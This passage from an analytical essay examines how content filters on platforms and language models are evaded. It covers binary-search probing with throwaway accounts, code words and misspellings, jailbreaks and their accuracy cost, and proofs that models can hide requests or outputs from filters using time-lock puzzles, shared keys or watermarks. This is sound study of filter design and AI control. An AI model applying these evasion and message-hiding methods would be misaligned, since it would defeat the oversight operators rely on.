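1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

Now suppose the operator flags 90% of failed tries and closes an account at its third flag. Each try then has a 0.1% chance of success and a 0.999 × 90% = 89.9% chance of a flag. In the remaining 10% of cases the try fails unnoticed and costs the writer nothing, so he can repeat it. Leaving those out, the share of tries that succeed is

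0.1 / (0.1 + 89.9) = 0.111%,

and the chance of a success before the third flag is

1 − (1 − 0.00111)³ = 0.33%.

The limit has cut the writer's chance from 63% to about a third of one percent. But if he can open 200 accounts, his chance is

1 − (1 − 0.0033)²⁰⁰ ≈ 49%.

He gets a little over three tries from each account, or about 670 in all, so he has recovered most of his original 1,000.

The cost of 200 accounts depends mainly on where he registers them. Platforms usually verify a new account by sending a code to a phone number, and some providers sell these verifications. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a verification cost an average of $0.10 in the United Kingdom, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan in the year to July 2025. Two hundred would cost $20, $52 or $986. The real cost may be higher, because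 not every purchase works. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another.

These calculations assume that the writer learns nothing from his failures. Suppose he has 1,000 versions of a message, ordered from the vaguest to the most explicit, and the filter passes every version up to some point. He wants the most explicit version that will pass. A blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If he sees whether each try passes, he can test the middle version, discard the half that the result rules out, and repeat. Ten tries are enough, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

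Four or five of those ten tries would be flagged. Two accounts would usually be enough, because he keeps what he learned from the first after the operator closes it. With few filters does every answer halve the possibilities, but the example shows why a rule that stops blind guessing can fail against someone who learns from each answer.

### Limiting tries, feedback and new identities

A limit on tries helps only if the writer can't cheaply start again under another name. A three-flag rule costs a determined writer about $20 at British prices. A verified identity, a paid subscription or an account with years of good history is much harder to replace. For the same reason, Kaushik and Hasan suggest that a user blocked in one Roblox game should face stricter filtering in the others.

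Closing accounts at the first flag would reduce the writer's chance of success with 200 accounts from 49% to 20%, but it would also close more innocent users' accounts. If the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages, someone who sends 100 messages a day will get three false flags in about two months. An operator who closes accounts automatically therefore has to let old flags expire or have a person check them.

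A filter's operator often can't hide blocks from the writer, although doing so would withhold the most useful information. Lowd and Meek's spammers sent their tests to their own account behind the filter, so they could see which messages got through without being told by the operator. A chatbot's user receives the output directly and can see whether an answer arrives. Where hiding blocks is possible, it also harms people whose harmless messages are blocked, because they don't know to complain or rephrase.

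An operator can at least make trial and error harder by revealing less about what the filter blocked. Masking individual words, as Roblox does, shows the writer exactly what to change, while rejecting the whole message leaves him to work out which words were blocked. Slower feedback also helps if the operator can retrain the filter before the writer finds wording that passes.

Operators also need to test filters against people who can adapt, because a fixed set of test messages measures only how well a filter handles a first try. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their tests to each of 12 published defences for language models. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the 12 had near-zero failure rates in their original evaluations.

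## What evasion costs the writer and the reader

A message that gets past a filter is useless if its readers can't understand it. Altered text is usually harder to read, and a language model that has to disguise its answers may get more of them wrong. A filter that can be evaded in many ways can therefore still be useful if few people bother to evade it or if the text that gets through is garbled.

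Suppose a phone maker's employee wants to post "Our next phone launches on 3 March" on a forum with 10,000 readers. The forum's filter blocks that sentence, so he posts it in code, and 300 readers work it out. The filter hasn't stopped the leak, but it has kept the launch date from 97% of the readers.

### Readability against detection

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, measured readability and detection on the same texts. They wrote 20 sentences of 10 to 15 words, each stating a common falsehood about COVID-19. GPT-4o picked the six words in each sentence that most made it look like misinformation. A researcher then altered those words, starting with the most important, at five levels from about 10% to about 50% of the sentence. Repeating this with seven kinds of alteration produced 700 texts.

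Seven language models then did two jobs. As filters, they judged whether each text contained misinformation. As readers, they tried to restore the original words, and an attempt counted only if it was at least 95% similar to the original. Fillies and colleagues fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each set of results. From the curves they estimated how many altered words it took for half of the texts to escape detection, and how many it took for understanding to fall below half. These are the estimates for GPT-4o-mini:

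| Kind of alteration | Altered words before half escape detection | Altered words before understanding falls below half |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Misspelling that forms another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Spelling by sound | over 5 | over 5 |
| Misspelling that forms no real word | over 5 | over 5 |

One code word was usually enough to make a sentence unintelligible to the reader, but it took nearly three to get the sentence past the filter. (An appendix gives 3.7 for the filter instead of 2.7, which would widen the gap.) Ordinary misspellings stayed readable, but the filter recognized them too, and it still caught more than 80% of the sentences at the highest level of alteration.

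A writer who wants a large audience needs text that does well on both counts. Fillies and colleagues express this as maximising

*U* × (1 − *D*),

where *U* is the share of readers who understand the text and *D* is the chance that the filter detects it. For *n* code words, the fitted curves for GPT-4o-mini are

1 − *D* = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.48(*n* − 2.71)))

*U* = 1 / (1 + e^(5.53(*n* − 0.85))).

No number of code words gives the writer a good result. With one code word, 7% of texts escape detection and 30% of readers understand, so the product of the two rates is about 2%. With two, 26% of texts escape, but hardly any readers understand, and the product falls below 0.1%.

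Misspellings that form another real word, such as "lunches" for "launches", are an exception. With five of them, the same calculation gives 75% × 47% = 35%, although the curve for understanding fits the data only loosely. Stronger models were even better readers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast could still restore most of these words at the highest level, but as filters they missed half of the texts after only three or four alterations. Fillies and colleagues suggest that detecting a claim and reconstructing its words depend on partly different features of the text. Altering a word can therefore make a filter miss the claim while leaving enough of the spelling for a reader to recover the word.

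### Models as stand-ins for readers

In the table, GPT-4o-mini is both the reader and the filter, so there is no capability gap between them. Combining the results for different models removes this limitation. For code words, the best of the seven readers lost the meaning after 1.2 altered words, while the first filter to fail did so at 1.7. The reader therefore fails before the filter in all 49 pairings. For misspellings that form real words, the three best readers fail later than six of the seven filters.

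However, none of the readers was a person, and a person can understand a sentence without recovering its exact words. If a writer changes "launches" to "goes on sale" and a reader restores it as "comes out", the reader has understood the meaning but scores zero. The low score for paraphrase in the table is therefore weak evidence that paraphrase confuses people.

In the Weibo study of homophones, Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues hired 22 Chinese speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and had three of them read each of the 608 altered posts. The readers recovered all of the original keywords in only 30% of readings, but reported difficulty following the post in only 3%. For 605 of the posts, most readers reported no difficulty. The difficulty figures are self-reported, and the instructions told readers that some words were homophones of the originals,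 which may have helped them. But they were also reading strangers' posts out of context, some about old news, so the intended readers might have found the posts easier.

Recovering the original is a fairer test for code words, because someone who doesn't know that "the parcel" means a phone has missed the point of the message. But the models in the experiment had no chance to learn the codes beforehand, and people who share a code do much better than outsiders.

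Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, tested how well people and language models understood 100 slang expressions that children use in games, videos and social media. "Let him cook", for example, can be encouragement or mockery, depending on the conversation. Children aged 11 to 14 explained 98% of the expressions correctly, compared with 72% for professional moderators, 68% for parents and between 58% and 68% for four language models. When asked whether an expression could be harmful, the children got 92% right, the moderators 38% and the best model 42%.

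The groups were small, with 24 children, 18 parents and 12 moderators. The researchers also marked the models' answers against interpretations that children had approved, which gives children an advantage if the same standard applied to everyone. Newer models would probably know more of the slang. Even so, people who share a vocabulary can understand each other with almost no difficulty while confusing the people and programs that moderate them. The vocabulary becomes a problem for writers when they want to reach people outside the group.

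A writer also loses readers whose searches miss the text. Someone who searches for news of the phone won't find a post that calls it a parcel, even if he would easily have guessed what it meant.

### Accuracy lost to disguise

A language model that has to disguise a whole answer may become less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on filters at the AI company Anthropic, reports a test of this with the company's model Claude Opus 4. The test used GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, and 32.3% and 49% under two disguises that broke up the question and altered the form of the answer.

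Guessing would score 25%, because each question has four options. The first disguise therefore removed

(74.2 − 32.3) / (74.2 − 25) = 85%

of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed 51%. Someone using the first disguise would get past a filter only to receive answers not much better than chance. Cunningham and colleagues were more worried by the difference between the two scores, because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that cost less.

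Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this kind of loss its name. A jailbreak is a prompting strategy that gets forbidden output past a model's safeguards, and the tax is the share of the model's accuracy that is lost in the process:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy.

The second accuracy figure covers only the questions that the model agrees to answer, so a refusal doesn't count as a wrong answer.

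Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, so it is hard to measure how much a jailbreak worsens a model's answers to dangerous requests. Nikolić and colleagues therefore made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals, and graded the answers. They also reworded arithmetic problems to be about things like bombs, so that a model's own safeguards would block them.

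Jailbreaks reduced accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems, and the most damaging jailbreak reduced this by 91%, to about 8%. Methods that reworded the request tended to reduce accuracy the most. Simply countermanding the instruction to refuse caused no loss, so the loss came from the jailbreak method and not from the safeguard. Claude 3.5 Haiku, tested on the reworded arithmetic, lost up to 26% of its accuracy.

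Many of these jailbreaks targeted the model's own refusals, and the answers would have been easily readable to an output filter. They are therefore less direct evidence about filters than the two disguises Cunningham and colleagues tested.

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much in larger Llama models as in smaller ones. Newer models don't follow this pattern, so filters may lose this advantage as generators improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on five sets of science questions, most of them about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could think at length before answering. On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.6's score fell from 92.4% to 87.3% when jailbroken,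 which was still higher than Opus 4's score in plain English.

Most of the 7.7% loss came from one set of questions about DNA cloning procedures, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. The average loss on the other four sets was about 3.5%. The stronger models could decode ciphers that the weaker ones could not, which probably explains much of the difference from the earlier study, where few attacks used ciphers. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined user might.

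The loss in performance was greater for work that took more reasoning. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals worked on a series of biology research tasks that took many steps and involved search tools and assistant models. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average. Depending on the cipher, the model also lapsed into plain text in between about a quarter and three-quarters of its messages, which a filter could have read. A user who worked harder on disguising the messages might lose less performance.

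One automated attack got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful test exchanges past Anthropic's deployed filter, while the models the filter was meant to protect lost less than 5% of their accuracy on the question sets. The attack reduced performance much more on the research tasks, but Zhu and colleagues think an attacker would probably adapt it to such tasks. They conclude that developers shouldn't count on a loss of ability when they argue that a model is safe to release.

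Operators may be able to preserve some of the performance loss that comes with evasion by filtering the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models could translate a cipher accurately but had difficulty reasoning in it. A model can avoid that difficulty when the filter checks only the final answer, because it can reason in plain English and then disguise the result. Checking the reasoning makes no difference to the phone maker, because a chatbot can reveal a date it already knows without reasoning.

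### Censorship as a tax

The best-developed case for a filter with holes comes from the political scientist Margaret Roberts, who argues in *Censored* (2018) that Chinese internet censorship works as a tax on information. It makes information slower, more expensive or more troublesome to find, but rarely impossible. She calls this "friction", and distinguishes it from fear, which relies on punishment, and from flooding, in which the government drowns out a subject with other material. In her view, the holes serve the government better than a perfect barrier would.

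The clearest example is the Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites. Anyone in China can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes traffic through another country, but few people do. Roberts's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017) reports that only 3% to 5% of urban residents said in surveys that they used a VPN. It also reports that about as many regular Twitter users posted from mainland China as from Hong Kong, where Twitter was not blocked, although the mainland had around 100 times as many people online.

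Only half of urban internet users knew that the Firewall existed. People who run into a blocked page may blame a technical fault, and few notice when someone else's post disappears. This helps the government, because people who experienced censorship in Roberts's experiments became less supportive of it.

Among people who knew the Firewall could be bypassed but didn't bypass it, many told researchers that they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much bother. Very few mentioned fear. This suggests that inconvenience was the main obstacle, though a frightened person might also tell a survey that he had no reason to use a VPN. Chinese websites also offered good substitutes for many of the blocked ones, which lowered demand. Without those substitutes, the same inconvenience might have stopped far fewer people.

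Friction failed when demand rose suddenly. When the government blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong, total Instagram use from the mainland fell. But many users didn't want to give it up, and Roberts and a colleague, William Hobbs, believe these users downloaded millions of VPNs. The VPNs also let them reach Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia, and use of those sites from China grew. Surveys suggest that many more people used VPNs in the days after the 2015 explosion in Tianjin.

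People who got round the Firewall were on average younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics than those who didn't. Roberts compares friction to a regressive tax because it burdens people with the most resources least. This suits a government that mainly wants to keep the general public from reading something, but it is a weakness for a company whose secrets are most valuable to journalists and competitors, who have the means and motive to find them.

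### One reader or a million

Suppose each reader has a 5% chance of bothering to decode a disguised message. A false rumour that would have reached a million people in plain words now reaches 50,000. If the harm depends on how many people believe the rumour, the filter has prevented most of it without blocking the disguised version.

Now suppose the message is the phone's launch date, and 100 people see it. The chance that at least one of them decodes it is

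1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

If that person publishes the date in plain words somewhere the filter doesn't reach, the other 99 no longer need to decode anything. Friction has then only delayed the leak, though the delay may still help if the launch is days away. If the employee writes to a journalist who is waiting for the message, the delay may be only a few minutes.

Fillies and colleagues assume that the writer wants to reach as many people as possible. That is reasonable for someone spreading misinformation on a large platform, and their results for code words support using an imperfect filter there. The assumption doesn't fit a person who asks a chatbot for something forbidden, because he is the only reader he needs and has already shown that he is willing to make an effort. He can also have a program decode the reply, which removes most of the effort of reading it. Evasion still makes the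 reply less accurate, but in the newest of these tests the loss was small for short questions and substantial only for long tasks.

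## Does a weaker filter have to fail? The mathematical arguments

In tests, people or models have gotten past particular filters, but a better filter might have stopped them. Two groups of researchers have looked for proofs that cover every filter of a given kind. Glukhov and colleagues argue from what the receiver might know, and their results apply to filters of any strength. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues argue mainly from the capability gap between filter and model, so their work applies more directly to small filters that check large models.

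### Rice's theorem

Suppose the phone maker's chatbot can also write small programs for customers, and the company forbids any program that would ever print the launch date. The filter then has to determine from a program's text whether the program would ever print that date.

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. This holds for every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

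Suppose a perfect filter for the phone maker's rule could tell whether any program would print the launch date. To find out whether a program Q ever finishes, someone could write a second program that runs Q with its output switched off and then prints the launch date. The second program would print the date only if Q finishes, so the filter's verdict would reveal whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the perfect filter can't exist.

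Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to models whose inputs and outputs have a maximum length. They point to virus detection as a sign that the problem is still hard in practice.

Rice's theorem also allows for a filter that makes only one kind of error. If a filter blocks every program it can't fully analyse, it never misses a forbidden one, though it produces many false positives. A company whose chatbot answers questions about phones could block code altogether and lose little. The theorem applies equally to a filter with far more computing power than the generator, so we can't use it to determine whether a weaker filter does worse.

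### Everything or nothing

Their second argument does apply to texts of limited length. It concerns reversible transformations, which turn each string into a different one so that a receiver who knows the rule can get the original back. The argument has three premises:

1. The generator can apply any reversible transformation that a user describes.
2. If a string is forbidden, its transformed version is also forbidden whenever the receiver can reverse the transformation.
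3. The filter doesn't know which transformations the receiver can reverse, so it has to allow for all of them.

The conclusion is that the operator must permit either every string or none.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the operator permits "Thank you for waiting" and forbids "Falcon launches on 3 March". One reversible transformation swaps these two sentences and leaves every other string unchanged. The generator could have started with the forbidden sentence and applied the swap to get "Thank you for waiting" (first premise). The filter has to allow for a receiver who knows the swap (third premise). "Thank you for waiting" is therefore forbidden (second premise), which contradicts the assumption that it is permitted. The same reasoning works for any other pair, so an operator who forbids one string has to forbid them all, even the refusal "I can't help with that", and the filter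 has nothing left to send.

The argument is valid, so any objection has to be to a premise, and the third is the weakest. A customer who has never heard of the swap learns nothing from "Thank you for waiting", so sending it to him isn't evasion. Under the premise, a receiver who might know the swap counts as one who does, and a postal censor who applied that rule would have to stop all mail.

The generator also has to know the transformation, which it usually learns from the prompt. A filter that reads the prompt can look for the instruction. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't cover such filters, though they expect the problems with programs and with split messages to remain. They also note that a user and a model could use a standard cryptographic method to agree on a key that stays secret even from a filter that reads every message. But the filter could end the conversation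 just because a customer and a support chatbot were exchanging very large numbers.

Another objection is that the information may be in the key rather than the text. To describe the swap in the proof, a user has to write out "Falcon launches on 3 March", so he already knows the date. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely know the forbidden text in advance and would need a transformation that works on any text, such as encryption.

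The one-time pad is a simple cipher that shifts each letter of a message by its own secret, random amount. A six-letter message has 26⁶ possible keys, or about 309 million, and each key decodes "THANKS" into a different string. One key gives "FALCON" and another gives "BANANA". A user who picks his key after seeing "THANKS" can get any six-letter word he likes, so he learns nothing. He does learn the code name if he and the model fixed the key beforehand and the model used it to encrypt "FALCON".

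The text is the same in both cases, so a filter that sees only the text can't distinguish them. The objections don't refute this part of the argument. But in practice, a random key will almost always turn "FALCON" into gibberish, which the filter can block. To hide the word in natural sentences, the user and the model need something like the shared-key method of Hopper and colleagues.

### Measuring what the receiver learns

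In later work, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, stopped asking whether a string is permissible and measured how much the user learns from it. If *p* is the probability that the user gives to the forbidden answer before the conversation and *q* the probability afterwards, the leakage is

*q* × log(*q* / *p*).

Suppose a customer starts out thinking that the phone is equally likely to launch on any day of the year. With logarithms to base 2, these are the leakages for different replies:

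| What the chatbot reveals | Probability given to 3 March | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/365 | 0 |
| The phone launches between March and May | 1/92 | 0.02 |
| It launches in the first week of March | 1/7 | 0.81 |
| It launches on 3 March | 1 | 8.51 |

The *q* in front of the logarithm gives more weight to answers that the user ends up believing. Without it, a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% would count as much as a rise from 10% to 90%.

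This measure avoids two of the problems with the earlier theorem. A text that the customer can't decode leaks nothing, because it leaves his probabilities unchanged. The same is true of a text that he decodes with a key he made up. The measure also covers hints and split messages, because it applies to a whole series of replies. In the researchers' tests, a series of harmless-looking questions extracted more forbidden information than an ordinary jailbreak and set off the filters less often.

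Glukhov and colleagues call a defence safe if the expected leakage per question stays below a limit ε, whatever the user asks and whatever he believed beforehand. Over *k* questions, the total is then at most *k*ε plus a term for replies that reveal more together than separately. One defence that meets the limit gives the model's real answer with probability

*t* = ε / (the most that any single question could leak)

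and otherwise sends an empty reply.

Suppose one question to the chatbot could reveal the exact date, which is a leakage of 8.51, and the company will accept a total leakage of 0.85 over ten questions. If the extra term is zero, ε is 0.085 and *t* is 1%, so the chatbot would ignore 99 questions out of 100, including those about battery life.

A better-designed defence could answer the battery questions every time. But the researchers prove that any defence with such a guarantee also limits what honest users can learn, and the limit is tightest for users whose questions overlap with the forbidden subject. For example, a shop that needs to know when to clear its shelves for the new phone wants much the same information as a competitor. The guarantee is also hard to implement, because the company would have to work out the most that any combination of questions could reveal to any user.

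The limits in both papers come from what the receiver already knows and can put together. They don't depend on the filter being weaker than the generator, so they would apply to a larger filter too.

### Time-lock puzzles

Ball and colleagues bring in the capability gap by means of the time-lock puzzle, a locked message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner designed the best-known version in 1996. The solver starts with a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by another number *n*, and repeats this *t* times. With a starting number of 2, *n* = 77 and *t* = 10, the results are

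4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16,

so the solution is 16.

The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because he knows the two primes he multiplied to get *n*, in this case 7 and 11. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A standard result in number theory lets him replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16.

In a real puzzle, *n* has hundreds of digits, so nobody else can find the two primes in a reasonable time. The maker finishes almost at once, while everyone else has to do all the squarings. Extra processors hardly help, because each squaring uses the result of the one before. The maker can encrypt a message with the solution as the key, which keeps it secret for roughly as long as the squarings take.

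Nobody has proved that these puzzles can't be solved faster. A large enough quantum computer could find the primes, but newer designs use problems that researchers expect to be hard for quantum computers too.

### Five theorems about filters

Ball and colleagues prove five theorems, each showing that there is a model for which a certain kind of filter fails. The first four each depend on an unproven but widely accepted assumption from cryptography. The fifth instead depends on a kind of watermark explained below.

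| Kind of filter | Assumption | Filters that fail | What the filter lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model | Time to open the puzzle |
| Prompt filter, where user and model share a secret key | One-way functions exist | All that run in polynomial time | The shared key |
| Prompt filter, where the model has a public key | Public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time | The model's private key |
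| Output filter | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient ones, even those with more computing power than the model | Time to open a far longer puzzle |
| Prompt filter that may rewrite | A watermark can survive the rewriting | All that run in polynomial time | The key to the watermark |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A filter runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. Lengthening the key soon makes the message too hard for such a filter to uncover, no matter how fast its computer is.

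### The prompt theorem and the size of the gap

The first theorem concerns a filter that checks prompts before they reach the model. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Harmless prompts vary enough that a user can hide random-looking information in their wording without changing their statistics, much as in Hopper and colleagues' method.
2. A suitably prepared time-lock puzzle looks random to anyone without the time to solve it.
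3. A prompt with a harmful request locked inside it therefore looks like a harmless prompt to a fast filter.
4. The model in the theorem has enough time to open the puzzle, and its designer has built it to do so.

If a filter could distinguish the two kinds of prompt, it could also distinguish the puzzle from random data faster than the argument assumes is possible. The filter therefore has to treat both kinds alike. If it blocks 1% of harmless prompts, it blocks about 1% of the harmful ones, and to block all the harmful ones it would have to block nearly all the harmless ones too.

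The capability gap matters between the third step and the fourth, and the proof requires it to be very large. If the puzzle takes *t* steps, the theorem covers only filters that take far fewer than *t*^ε steps, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the theorem doesn't specify. (This ε is unrelated to the leakage limit.) If ε were 1/2 and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the filter would have to be more than a million times faster than the model. By contrast, a 4-billion-parameter filter does about an eighteenth as much computation per token as a 70-billion-parameter model.

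*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, concludes that filtering takes resources comparable to the model's own, and that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. That goes further than the theorem, which doesn't rule out a filter that uses a tenth of the model's computation. If the squarings can't be sped up at all, a much smaller gap in computation would probably be enough, but the theorem doesn't assume this.

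The theorem also allows the model to be any program that produces probabilities for the next token, including one that does all *t* squarings before it writes anything. A real language model does a fixed and fairly short series of steps for each token. To solve a long puzzle, it would have to write out its working or use a tool, and the operator could monitor either.

The attack in the theorem hides only the prompt, which is the most important limitation for a company that filters outputs. Once the model solves the puzzle, it answers the harmful request in plain text, so an output filter that recognises forbidden answers could still block the response.

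### When the user and the model share a key

The second and third theorems hold even if the filter is no faster than the model. The user and the model are like the prisoners in Simmons's problem, and the filter is like the warden who reads their messages. If the user and the model share a secret key, the user can hide an encrypted request in a harmless-looking prompt, and no polynomial-time filter can detect it. A public key also works, because only the model can decrypt what users encrypt with it.

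In both cases the model knows something the filter doesn't, and giving the filter more computing power doesn't change that. Both cases also require someone to give the model a secret key and build it to act on hidden requests. A model that its developer trained honestly has no such key, although someone could plant one in it.

### Harm that only an oracle can see

The fourth theorem is about output filters and at first appears to be the strongest. According to the theorem, for every ordinary model there is another model of similar speed whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the ordinary model's outputs. This holds even if the filter uses more computing power than the model and can read the prompt.

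The result depends on how harm is judged. Ball and colleagues use an "oracle", a function that scores each text for harm, and think of it as the outside world, which eventually shows whether a text does damage. Neither the model nor the filter can consult the oracle when the model is in use.

In the proof, the model locks a harmful message in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in ordinary-looking text. Making the puzzle is quick, but opening it takes 2^λ steps, where λ sets the level of security. If λ is 100, a computer doing a billion steps a second needs about 40 trillion years. The oracle can open the puzzle because it is a mathematical definition and doesn't have to run on a computer.

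If the phone maker's chatbot locked the launch date in such a puzzle, the filter would miss it, but so would every customer, journalist and competitor, and the secret would be safe. The filter would not have failed under the ordinary meaning of evasion. The text counts as harmful only because the proof defines an oracle that classifies it as harmful.

Ball and colleagues note that the puzzle can be shorter. The oracle then stands for a reader who can actually open it, but the theorem covers only filters that have much less time than the reader. The result therefore depends on a capability gap again, this time between the filter and the reader. The 2026 version concludes that output filters fail if they have less computing power than the end user.

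That situation is realistic. The filter that Yu and colleagues timed spent 36 milliseconds on each call, and a reader who gives his computer an hour has

3,600 / 0.036 = 100,000

times as long. Unlike the one-time pad, the puzzle doesn't require the model and the reader to share a secret. The reader does have to know that there is something to open and how to open it, and someone still has to build a model that hides messages in this way.

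Ball and colleagues also consider a different kind of harm, in which an AI writes a complicated business plan to cut costs and subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics. Such a plan may be hard to judge even though it contains no hidden message, because its consequences are hard to foresee. They conclude that sometimes the only way to find out how harmful an output is would be to act on it. This may well be true of some business plans, but the theorem doesn't show it, because the difficulty in the proof comes entirely from the puzzle.

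### Filters that rewrite

The fifth theorem covers filters that can reword a prompt as well as block it. It relies on watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that let the owner of a key recognise text from a particular source. Suppose a watermark survives every edit the filter is allowed to make. A user can then send a harmless-looking prompt containing the watermark, which the filter can't detect, and a model that holds the key can respond to the watermark by producing something harmful.

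The formal statement of the theorem requires a shared key, which the informal one omits, so this is another case of a user and a model working together. The watermark also only needs to signal whether the model should misbehave.

How much the theorem rules out depends on how much rewriting a watermark can survive. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who designed a watermark for OpenAI, explains that a student could remove it by asking ChatGPT for an essay in French and putting the result through a translation program. Whether a watermark can survive translation and paraphrase is still an open question. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a filter that rewrites prompts thoroughly enough to remove a watermark. It also applies only to prompts, so it doesn't settle what a filter can do by rewriting outputs.

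### Intelligence and judgment

In their 2025 version, Ball and colleagues argue that an aligned AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, which means a developer can't make a powerful model safe by leaving the judgment to a separate filter. They are partly responding to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others to have a trustworthy AI without goals of its own check the actions of a more powerful one. Ball and colleagues say a weaker checker can't reliably block every harmful prompt, and they ask why anyone would still use the untrusted model if the checker were just as capable.

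Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, notes from an MIT course, add that an equally powerful filter would need aligning as much as the model does. But an operator could have good reasons to run two models of the same size. A filter that is good at judging replies may be bad at writing them, and a bank or a weapons laboratory might gladly pay for a second model, even though it roughly doubles the cost of computation. The theorems that rely on time-lock puzzles don't show that a filter as powerful as the model would fail on prompts.

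The 2026 version drops the sentence about judgment from its abstract but keeps the narrower claim that no filter can make a model safe without access to the model's internals.

Even the narrower claim needs care, because the models in the proofs were constructed for the proofs. Under the prompt theorem, every ordinary model has an altered version that prompt filters can't protect. As Gluch and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that anyone can get past the ordinary model's safeguards. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* overstates the results by saying they should hold for any filter-based system. The phone maker's chatbot, for example, won't look for time-lock puzzles in customers' questions unless someone has built or trained it to.

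Ball and colleagues answer that an outside body, such as a regulator, may have to filter a model whose workings it can't inspect. Its filter has to be safe for any model, so a single bad model is enough to rule out a guarantee. This argument is convincing for an outside body, but a company that trained its own chatbot knows much more about the model than a regulator does.

They also argue from experience that contrived weaknesses often turn into real ones in cryptography. In 2016, for example, a thief took more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, through a flaw that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. Quanta Magazine reports that follow-up work inspired by the theorem found the prompt-side weakness in several deployed AI systems.

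Another common reply is that worst cases aren't typical. Virus scanners are useful even though Rice's theorem rules out a perfect one, and a filter that misses only cleverly locked messages would still stop nearly all the harmful messages people send. This reply works better against Rice's theorem than against Ball and colleagues' result. Rice's theorem shows only that every filter gets some program wrong, and such programs may be rare. In Ball and colleagues' result, a fast filter does hardly better than guessing on almost every prompt that contains a time-lock puzzle. The worst case in their result is the choice of model. If the model opens such puzzles, getting a harmful prompt past the filter is easy every time.

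The theorems also assume that the filter can't look inside the model. In the proof about prompts, the model unlocks the harmful request and then acts on it, so at some point the request exists in readable form inside the model. In the proof about outputs, the model has the harmful message before locking it. A monitor that reads the model's internal state, such as an activation probe, might detect the request or the message without solving any puzzle.

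However, access to a network's internals doesn't guarantee that all of its behaviour can be found. Aaronson expects that in the worst case a neural network could hide some of its behaviour cryptographically, even from someone who has all its parameters. No known method always quickly answers even some simple questions about a network, such as whether any input would make it give a particular output.

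## From human users to language models

The proofs about filters concern models that someone built to defeat them, but the people who got past real filters had no special equipment. To predict what an ordinary language model will do, we have to argue from the human record:

1. People of ordinary skill got past token-level filters when they had a motive, feedback about what the filter blocked, and a receiver who could decode the result.
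2. Strong language models have at least as much skill.
3. Strong language models will therefore get past such filters when they also have a motive, feedback and a receiver.

The evidence for the first premise is biased towards success, because people write about codes that worked more often than about codes that failed. Studies that counted failures found less success. Adding random words got almost no spam past Graham-Cumming's filter, and respelling didn't prevent the removal of posts on Weibo. But neither attempt used feedback, so their failures are consistent with the premise.

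The second premise is easy to accept. Roblox players, many of them children, got past the filter by altering letters and splitting words. Answering hard science questions in cipher takes far more skill, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do it with little loss of accuracy.

A language model that can disguise a message won't necessarily do so, because it may lack a motive, feedback or a receiver. How often it has all three depends mostly on whether a user has asked it to evade the filter.

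### When a user asks

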